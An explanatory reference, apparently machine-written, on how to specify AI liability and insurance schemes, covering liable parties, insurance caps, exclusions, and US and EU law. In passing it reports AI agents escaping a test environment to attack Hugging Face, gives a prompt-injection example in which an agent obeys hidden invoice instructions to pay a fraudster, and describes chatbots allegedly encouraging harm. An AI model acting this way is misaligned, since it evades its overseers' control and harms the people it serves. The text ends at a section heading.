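# How to specify an AI liability or insurance scheme: who pays, how premiums are set and who runs it

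## What a liability or insurance scheme must settle before it can work

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. A person who suffers an injury or a financial loss can sue whoever caused it. If the court finds for the victim, it orders the defendant to pay damages, which should put the victim roughly where they would have been without the harm. Legal systems differ on what the victim has to show. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. A company that expects to pay for its accidents also has a financial reason to prevent them.

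Many writers want to apply these rules to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some want stricter liability, and some want compulsory insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends both strict liability for some AI harms and mandatory insurance for certain applications.

Under liability insurance, a customer pays a premium and the insurer pays the damages the customer owes, up to a limit. The customer pays anything above the limit. Insurers make this work by pooling many customers' risks. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss, it expects to pay about $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. It can charge each firm a little over $10,000, plus its own costs, and stay solvent. To protect itself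 against bad years, it buys reinsurance, under which another company pays part of its claims in return for part of the premium.

Insurance of this kind depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that does not expect to be held liable has no reason to buy cover. They argue that requiring cover by law would not solve this, because the insurance would no longer track the risk. If no court awards damages, a careless developer costs its insurer no more than a careful one, so the insurer has no reason to charge them differently. Contracts can allocate losses between a developer and its customers, but not losses to third parties, who had no chance to bargain.

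In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a UK disputes law firm, considers which insurance policies would cover such an attack. The victim's own cyber policy may well pay, since typical wordings cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever gains it. The operator's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally applies only if someone alleges that the operator committed a wrongful act or omission. If nobody at the company made a mistake, a claimant may struggle to prove one. A strict liability rule would make the operator owe damages anyway, but its insurer would owe nothing unless the policy wording also changed.

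Liability in turn needs insurance, or something like it, because a court can collect only what a defendant has. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and damages it cannot pay do not deter it. Insurance makes more money available for damages, but it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

### An invented developer

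The calculations from here on use an invented developer. Its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real company. The developer has $20 billion in assets that courts can take to pay damages. In any year it faces a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, a 0.5% chance of a $5 billion loss and a 0.02% chance of a $200 billion loss. All the harm falls on outsiders and, for now, the law makes the developer liable for all of it.

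| Size of loss | Chance in a year | Expected loss per year | Expected payment if courts can reach only $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | $25 million | $25 million |
| $200 billion | 0.02% | $40 million | $4 million |
| Total | | $75 million | $39 million |

Expected loss is the probability of each loss multiplied by its size, summed over all losses. Here it is $75 million a year, more than half of it from an event with a yearly chance of one in 5,000. In about nine years out of ten no loss occurs, so the developer and its insurer will learn very little from experience about the figure that matters most.

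The last column shows the effect of judgment-proofness. An uninsured developer that considers only its own money treats its risk as costing $39 million a year. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million a year and eliminates the chance of the $200 billion loss. The measure is worth buying because it saves society an expected $40 million a year, but it saves the developer only $4 million, so the developer won't buy it, even under perfect strict liability.

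Some real developers are richer than this one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as showing about $131 billion on hand, which still falls short of $200 billion. Thezvi also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the money it has today may not be there for a court to award in five years.

### The insurance market at the end of 2026

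Most existing cover for AI losses is unintended. Insurers wrote their standard business policies before they had considered generative AI, so the wording neither includes nor excludes it. The industry calls this cover "silent". The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026.

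Insurers have been preparing to explicitly exclude AI risks from policies that did not mention AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites press reports that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* later reported 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

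Actual cover has changed less than these numbers suggest, because an insurer that files an exclusion gains permission to use it but may never do so. AIG, one of the largest filers, told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably grow, but has also said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, as CSIS notes. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and thinks policyholders should worry more about older, broadly worded exclusions that happen to apply to AI claims. Buyers are also pushing back. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that AI exclusions would be a backward step, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. How widely insurers apply the exclusions they have filed will depend on the coming rounds of policy renewals.

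Insurance cover that explicitly names AI is growing from a small base, and nearly all of it serves businesses that use AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the maximum for specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cowbell plans to sell a standalone AI liability policy to small and medium-sized US firms from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Ordinary cyber insurance may cover AI under a separate, lower cap. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays $500,000 on an AI claim.

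The best-known figure for AI developers' own cover comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, citing unnamed people familiar with the policy. The figure is more than a year old, but nothing said publicly since suggests a market of a very different size. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells insurance in this market and gains from talk of scarcity, but an insurer that could supply that cover would presumably be selling it.

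Anthropic has already incurred a large AI loss. It settled a copyright suit by authors for $1.5 billion plus interest, paid $300 million in 2025 and carried the other $1.2 billion as a liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that the company's insurance did not cover the whole settlement. A policy the size of OpenAI's would have covered a fifth of it.

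Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company itself warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover. An expert told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to go public routinely publish long lists of risks, so the warning alone is weak evidence. The policy limits on sale are better evidence for the same conclusion.

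For the invented developer, a policy with a $50 million limit would pay half of the smallest loss and 1% of the $5 billion loss. A policy with a $300 million limit would pay the smallest loss in full, 6% of the $5 billion loss and 0.15% of the largest. The insurer behind the larger policy would pay, on average, about $11.6 million a year out of an expected loss of $75 million.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, checked generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. Three problems stood out, and they help explain why the limits are so low: the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer can see. As for the size of the average loss, CSIS points to a range from 812 Canadian dollars, over wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic.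 The information gap exposes an insurer to moral hazard and to adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to want cover most.

The largest possible loss is the hardest of these to set, because AI undermines pooling. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If they all run the same model and one fault hits them all, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. Reinsurance helps less than usual, since the same fault may hit the reinsurer's other customers in the same week. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an Aon executive has said the industry can absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from a single AI provider's error.

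Legislation can fix part of this shortage. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, that sorts AI losses by how insurable they look. Operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable, but failures that hit many organisations at once and losses where responsibility is unclear do not. A legislature can make responsibility clearer and require developers to show insurers how they test and supervise their models, but neither step would make a $200 billion loss smaller, so somebody still has to decide who pays for a loss of that size.

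### Seven things to settle

The later sections judge every scheme by whether a court, an underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) and an agency could each act on the text without inventing a rule. This test is original to this reference. It measures only completeness, so a bad scheme can still pass. A scheme can also pass without specifying a number for everything. "Reasonable care" passes because courts have long practice in applying it, as does a clause that tells a named agency to set the limit each year by a stated method. "Adequate insurance" fails because three honest underwriters could read it as $10 million, $1 billion and whatever amount the market offers.

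A proposal that frontier labs should carry insurance leaves open who may insure them, how much cover they need and which harms it must include. A developer could comply by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns, and buying from it a $1 million policy that excludes generative AI. Some people do propose insurance in nearly such general terms. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern deep learning, has called on governments to mandate liability insurance for AI companies on the model of nuclear power. The nuclear model does settle some of these questions, through the US law known as the Price-Anderson Act.

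| To settle | What "frontier labs should carry insurance" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Liable party | Which companies count as frontier labs? Does the developer pay when a customer modified or misused the model? |
| Covered event | Which harms count, and what must a victim prove about the model's part in them? |
| Required cover | How high must the limit be, and may a developer show its own assets instead? |
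| Price rule | Who sets the premium, from what evidence, and must it fall when the developer takes more care? |
| Payer above the limit | Who pays the rest: the developer, its competitors, the government or the victims? |
| Conditions on conduct | What must the developer do to keep its cover, and does a victim still get paid if it breaks the conditions? |
| Institutions with legal authority | Who may sell the cover, who may inspect the developer, and who can stop it from operating uninsured? |

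Each answer constrains the others. An underwriter can't price a policy until the text defines the event it covers, and a required limit of $5 billion has little effect if the law leaves the developer liable for almost none of the harm. Where the text is silent, a default sometimes applies. If it names no payer above the limit, for example, the developer pays until its money runs out and the victims bear the rest. If the invented developer causes its $200 billion loss without insurance, the victims bear $180 billion.

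## Deciding who is liable

In early 2025 the Chinese startup Monica released Manus, an AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and could operate a computer on its customer's behalf. If a business had used Manus and it had damaged a stranger's property, the stranger could have tried to sue a model developer, Monica, the business or the user who typed the instructions. Unless a statute specifies who is liable, the victim's lawyers choose whom to sue. Ball (2025) discusses Manus in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and expects the lawyers to sue Anthropic, however little it contributed to the damage, because the legal system rewards suing whichever party has the most money.

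### Who can prevent the harm, who knows about it and who can pay

Economists usually want liability to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. The invented developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss, which is an expected cost of $25 million a year. Suppose the developer could halve that chance by spending $5 million a year on safeguards, and the 1,000 businesses that deploy its model could do the same by spending $20,000 each on human checks, or $20 million in total. The developer should then be liable. If the checks cost only $2,000 per business, or $2 million in total, the businesses should be liable instead.

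Legislators will rarely have such numbers, so they have to reason from who controls what. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reviews economic studies which find that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. A business that deploys a model can also reduce harm, but it can do less as models become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than the business does. A business can't guard against a weakness that the developer found in testing and didn't disclose. But businesses and users also know some things that the developer doesn't. Only the hospital knows that its staff are using a general chatbot to set drug doses, and only the user knows that a question about locks is preparation for a burglary.

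The developer is also usually the party most able to pay, but this is the weakest reason for making anyone liable, because a law can require a poorer party to buy insurance. Assigning liability on this basis also rewards suing whoever has the most money, which worries Ball.

### Contracts move the cost only among those who sign

Companies that deal with each other can shift liability costs by contract, so whom the law makes liable matters less between them than it seems. A developer that is liable for harm to strangers can demand an indemnity, a promise of reimbursement, from each business that uses its model. If the business is liable instead, it can ask the developer for an indemnity or a lower price. In theory, they will leave the cost with whichever can reduce the risk more cheaply.

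An indemnity is worth no more than the assets of the company that gives it. If a startup with $10 million indemnifies a developer against a $5 billion loss, it can pay at most 0.2% of that loss. Small customers also tend to accept a large developer's standard terms without negotiating, so the cost may fall on the party with the least bargaining power.

A contract cannot limit the claims of people who never agreed to it, so only the law can decide whom they may sue. In September 2026, teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at their school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they allege that OpenAI knew from the suspect's use of ChatGPT that she was planning an attack and chose not to warn the authorities. The suspect's terms of service could not reduce their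 claims. At most, those terms could give OpenAI a right to reimbursement from an individual, which is worth very little compared with the harm.

### Fault, and how several defendants share a loss

Negligence and strict liability are rules for deciding when a defendant must pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favors strict liability because it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field, and because it rewards developers for finding new precautions, whereas negligence requires them only to adopt established ones. Under negligence, if no competitor uses the invented developer's $30 million safety measure, a court may well find that leaving it out was reasonable, and the developer would then owe nothing for the $200 billion loss the measure would have prevented.

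Critics usually object that strict liability will hold back useful products, because a developer captures only part of the benefit its models bring to society. Weil answers that governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants or tax credits, instead of letting developers pass their risks to others. That is sound economics, but it relies on a legislature enacting both strict liability and the subsidies. Strict liability may also be less simple than it looks, because US product liability law holds a manufacturer strictly liable only if the product was defective, and deciding whether a design was defective can be much like deciding whether the designer was careless.

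When several parties contributed to a loss, the law also needs a rule for sharing it. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything from any one of them, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares. Channelling places all the liability on one party. Suppose the $5 billion loss occurs, a court holds the developer 60% responsible and a deploying business 40%, and the business has $50 million.

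| Rule | Victims collect | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3.05 billion | $3 billion |
| Joint and several liability | $5 billion | $4.95 billion, after recovering $50 million from the business |
| Channelling to the developer | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Channelling to the business | $50 million | Nothing |

If the developer is rich, joint and several liability costs it nearly as much as channelling does, but channelling spares the business a lawsuit and the need to insure. If the developer is poor, victims do much better under joint and several liability because they can still recover damages from the other liable parties.

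### Trout's rule for catastrophes

Trout proposes that frontier developers bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He models this on liability for nuclear power. Ordinary liability law would still cover other harms.

He argues that strict liability follows from the research on least-cost avoiders and from the principle that, in fairness, a party that imposes a large and one-sided risk on others should pay if the harm occurs. The developer would lose most defences based on its own care or the victim's conduct. It could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

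Trout makes the developer exclusively liable, to reduce litigation and to get more cover out of a small insurance market. For example, suppose an insurer can afford to lose at most $300 million in one event. If it covers the developer, the product company and the deploying business, and victims can sue all three, it can safely offer each only $100 million of cover. It can offer the developer the full $300 million if victims can sue only the developer. US nuclear law achieves a similar result by letting victims sue a reactor's suppliers but having the reactor operator's cover pay on behalf of whoever is liable.

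The cap needs the most defending. Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a legal cap set well above what developers own, combined with compulsory insurance, increases what they actually pay. The running example supports this. The invented developer expects to pay $39 million a year if it has no insurance and no cap, and $55 million if it has a $100 billion cap and insurance up to that amount. Trout adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that beyond some point (he mentions $200 billion) more liability would make developers do less without making them more careful.

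Weil was responding to a suggestion by three other writers that the nuclear model might suit AI, but his objection applies here too. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so capping its operator's liability does little to reduce safety. But nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the very largest losses. Under the $100 billion cap, the public would bear the remaining $20 million a year of the invented developer's expected loss, which amounts to a subsidy.

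Whether the subsidy also reduces safety depends on how high the cap is. The $30 million measure eliminates a one-in-5,000 chance of the largest loss. It pays for itself only if the developer or its insurer would owe at least $150 billion for that loss and the premium falls to reflect the lower risk. Trout's $200 billion is high enough. A cap near the few hundred million dollars that insurers now offer would be far too low, but a legislature that wanted affordable premiums would be tempted to set one there.

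Exclusive liability also weakens the incentive for everyone except the developer to take care. A business that connects an agent to a power grid without any human check would owe nothing for the resulting damage. Trout's evidence that deployers matter less as autonomy grows only partly answers this problem, because deployers can still matter a lot when they are the ones who could take easy precautions. A better answer is recourse, the developer's right to recover money from others after it has paid the victims. The international nuclear conventions allow an operator recourse against a person who intended the damage, or where a written contract expressly provides for it.

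The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, so it cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Anyone with the parameters can also remove the model's safeguards, often cheaply. Ball notes that a developer could always have been more careful by keeping its model closed, and concludes that even a negligence rule would amount to strict liability for open-weight releases. Weil is more willing to accept that result. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. He would not hold it liable if a rival lab learned from the model, pushed competitors to hurry and so contributed to an accident elsewhere. An exclusive rule must set the point at which someone who modifies a model takes over the original developer's liability.

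Exclusive liability works worst when the developer is foreign. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) points out that a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred, and suggests treaties under which each country enforces the other's judgments. Until such treaties exist, exclusive liability could leave victims worse off than ordinary law does. For example, if a US business deploys a model from a foreign lab with no US assets, the victims can sue only the lab, and they cannot collect from it.

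### Ball's shield for certified developers

Ball instead proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they agree to be audited. A developer could volunteer for annual audits by a government-licensed private body. While the developer held that body's certificate, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over harm from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover the developer's own use of its models or claims under statutes such as consumer protection law. Nor would it cover an attack by agents that escaped from their own developer's tests, like the one on Hugging Face.

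Ball's main argument compares AI to phone lines and electricity, foundational technologies whose misuse he thinks statutes and regulators handle better than lawsuits. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and nobody sues an electricity supplier because a customer misused the current. Tort liability usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Since people use intelligence for everything they do, Ball doubts that any misuse of a human-level AI would count as unforeseeable, so developers could end up paying for whatever harm people cause by misusing it.

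Ball also has practical complaints. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so they set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. By his account, only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, against an estimated 85% under the US scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. That comparison counts against lawsuits as a way of compensating people, but it does little to support the shield, because Ball doesn't propose a compensation fund to replace lawsuits.

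The phone analogy is the weakest point, because a phone company carries what its customers say, while a chatbot composes the answer. Ball lists precautions for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility, and they include monitoring for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get around safeguards. The developer therefore looks like the least-cost avoider for those kinds of misuse. Ball accepts that developers must bear a meaningful part of the cost of the harm their systems enable, and he relies on certification to make them do so. How well the bargain works therefore depends on the certifiers' standards. The victim has a claim against the misuser, who may have no assets to pay it.

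Ball leaves room for a weaker shield, such as one that stops at $500 million of property damage. Above that figure, developers would have either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. Suppose customers' misuse caused all of the invented developer's losses. The full shield would reduce its expected payments from $39 million a year to zero, while a shield that ended at $500 million would leave $29 million. The weaker shield is much easier to defend because it keeps small claims out of court and preserves most of the deterrent.

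Either version would need a definition of misuse, which lawyers would dispute. In one pending case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI could argue that a violent man misused ChatGPT, while Adams's estate could argue that the product was defective and endangered a bystander.

### US law: judges are choosing case by case

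No federal statute assigns liability for harm caused by a frontier model, so judges are applying state tort law. One of the first important rulings came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her son, who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed, treating the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026).

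The ruling also left open whether Google, as a supplier, could be liable. The complaint said that Google had contributed technology and essential infrastructure to the app. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, an analysis by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court held that this could make Google liable as the manufacturer of a component part. The judge also refused to rule out liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*. The ruling could matter to other developers whose models run inside someone else's app, although Google's position was unusual. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the technology began at Google and left with its creators, and Google later licensed it and hired key engineers. An ordinary supplier of model access might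 be less likely to be held liable. The decision also came before trial, so it settled only what the mother could try to prove.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents of a user who died hedge by pleading both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would probably fail, since product liability law does not cover services.

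Negligence claims may not be a reliable fallback when a product is not defective. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, about HIV drugs, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had no duty to bring out a safer drug sooner. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the court also expressed "significant doubts" about negligence claims over products that are not defective. An AI developer that sold an older model while holding back a safer one might cite the case. But the court did not base its decision on those doubts, and a concurring justice thought some negligence claims could survive without a defect.

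Courts have decided even less about harm to people other than the user. Adams's estate is suing in the coordinated California proceeding, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because the California one existed. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others is a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

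Suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the misuse question more directly. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that the company later added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. On 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported that OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the amended suits as well. If arguments like these succeed widely, developers will get much of the protection that Ball wants them to earn without having to do anything to earn it.

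State governments are suing too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued earlier, so similar claims are now before nine state courts, which may rule differently. Ball's shield would not stop such claims where they rest on consumer protection or privacy statutes.

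### EU law: a wide net over a narrow set of harms

The European Union has legislated on several points that US courts have not settled. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and so are the makers of defective components, which can include a model inside someone else's app. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is treated as its manufacturer.

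If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims also sue its importer and authorised representative, or certain logistics companies if there is neither. This closes much of the gap that foreign developers leave in Trout's rule. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude liability to victims. If a defect contributed to the damage, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, which is close to the opposite of Ball's shield. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

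The directive can make many parties liable, but only for a few kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. They can't claim for property they use only professionally, or for any data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. If the $5 billion loss in the invented example consisted of businesses' lost revenue, the developer would owe nothing under the directive.

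Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself give a victim a claim against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline must rely on its existing rules. Those rules mostly derive from a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the harms that the first directive leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company that loses money through someone else's careless use of AI must therefore rely on whichever member state's tort law applies.

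### The minimum a text must say

A liability clause has to specify the liable party, the standard of fault, the defences and the rights of recourse. The right-hand column below gives an example of a rule that channels liability to one party and closes the main gaps. A legislature could choose differently on every line and still write an equally clear clause.

| Item | Too vague to apply | Wording a court could apply |
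|---|---|---|
| Liable party | "The responsible AI company" | The company that trained the model, and nobody else, with two exceptions. A company that retrains the model or removes its safeguards is liable instead for harm which that change caused. If the developer has too few assets in this country to pay a judgment, the company that first supplied the model here is also liable. |
| Standard of fault | "Appropriate accountability" | The liable party pays whether or not it took reasonable care. |
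| Defences | "The usual defences" | The claimant deliberately caused the harm or failed to take reasonable steps to limit it. Misuse by a third party is no defence. |
| Recourse | Nothing | After paying the victims, the liable party may recover from anyone who intended the harm and from any customer that broke a written safety condition. |

The rule on recourse affects the price of insurance as well as customers' behaviour. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from others, so it will charge less if there is somebody solvent to recover from.

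## Defining the covered event and proving a claim

A law that makes the developer liable also has to specify which harms the developer is liable for, and "harm caused by AI" is too vague. Suppose a company's AI agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions to send $2 million to a fraudster. The agent follows them, an employee approves the payment without checking it, and the money is sent. A lawyer could truthfully say the loss was caused by the fraudster, the model that obeyed text it should have ignored, the software company that built the agent and gave it access to a bank account, or the careless employee.

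Insurers have the same difficulty, because they sell separate policies for crime, cyberattacks, faulty technology and professional mistakes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), and point out that one loss can fit several kinds of policy, depending on whether the claimant treats AI as the cause, the tool, the product that failed or part of the background.

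A workable definition of the covered event states which harms count, how severe they must be, how much the model must have contributed to them, which losses are excluded, when the harm must occur or the claim must be made, and who decides whether an event qualifies.

### Which harms, and how large

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, contains one of the few severity thresholds already in force. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

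- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 doesn't make developers pay victims, so a legislature that borrowed its $1 billion threshold for a liability scheme would be using it for a new purpose. Claimants rarely know everyone's combined losses when they sue. If special rules apply above $1 billion, a hospital that lost $3 million can't tell which rules govern its claim until everyone else has counted their losses. Lost income also may not count as "loss of property", so an outage that cost businesses $5 billion in sales might never reach the threshold.

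Trout defines his Critical AI Occurrences more widely, to include events that easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would then come under strict liability. That makes sense as deterrence, since a developer that avoided disaster by luck was just as dangerous as one that caused it. But "easily could have" gives a judge very little to work with. Trout suggests criteria, including monetary thresholds, specific technical failures, types of threat, and the people or objects affected, but doesn't choose among them. The last two look most useful because an investigator can often check them within days, for example by finding out whether AI agents got into a water company's control system.

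### How much the model must have contributed

SB 53 asks whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed in 2025, would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York test would exclude many losses from misuse, since a developer could argue that any particular crime was improbable. SB 53 disregards information that was publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a claimant using its definition might have to prove that a criminal couldn't have found the same instructions on the web.

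Proof is hardest when a model makes a common harm more common. Courts normally require victims to show that, more likely than not, they would have escaped harm without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a model raises the number of cases of one kind of fraud from 1,000 a year to 1,500. The model causes a third of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the model caused their loss, so all 1,500 lose in court and the developer pays nothing. A legislature could instead require the developer to pay every victim a third of their loss. The developer would then pay about as much as the total loss the model caused, although two-thirds of the money would go to people who would have been defrauded anyway.

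*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test for losses caused by a single decision by an agent. Investigators run the same prompts on the underlying model without the customer's software around it, then check the customer's training data and instructions. If the bare model makes the same mistake, the developer is probably responsible. But models can answer differently each time, so one matching error is weak evidence. The test also works only if someone kept the logs.

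### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office's exclusions for generative AI come in three forms, which PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) prints in full.

| Form | Cover it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some breaches of privacy |
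| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a separate policy for products and completed work |

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but note that it does not distinguish between chatbots that wait for the next question and agents that act by themselves.

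The exclusion is broad mainly because of the words "arising out of". The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that it may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The wording also doesn't require the policyholder to have used the AI, so a builder could lose cover for a collapsed wall because a supplier asked a chatbot for a load calculation.

Some insurers exclude AI claims in broad terms. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, though only if the policyholder used it. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, quoted in Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), defines AI to include systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions from their inputs. That definition would cover much credit-scoring software,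 which generates no content. National Law Review notes that courts have yet to test how far these exclusions reach.

These forms could defeat an insurance mandate. An injury that a model materially contributed to almost certainly also arose out of generative AI, so a developer could satisfy a requirement to carry "general liability insurance" with a policy that excludes nearly everything the legislature was worried about. The mandate has to require cover for whatever the statute makes the developer liable for, and list the only exclusions an insurer may add. Cowbell's forthcoming policy is a better starting point for the wording, because an underwriter can test how often a system does the things it covers. According to National Law Review, the policy covers an "AI Incident", such as a system exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output.

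### Who decides that an event qualifies

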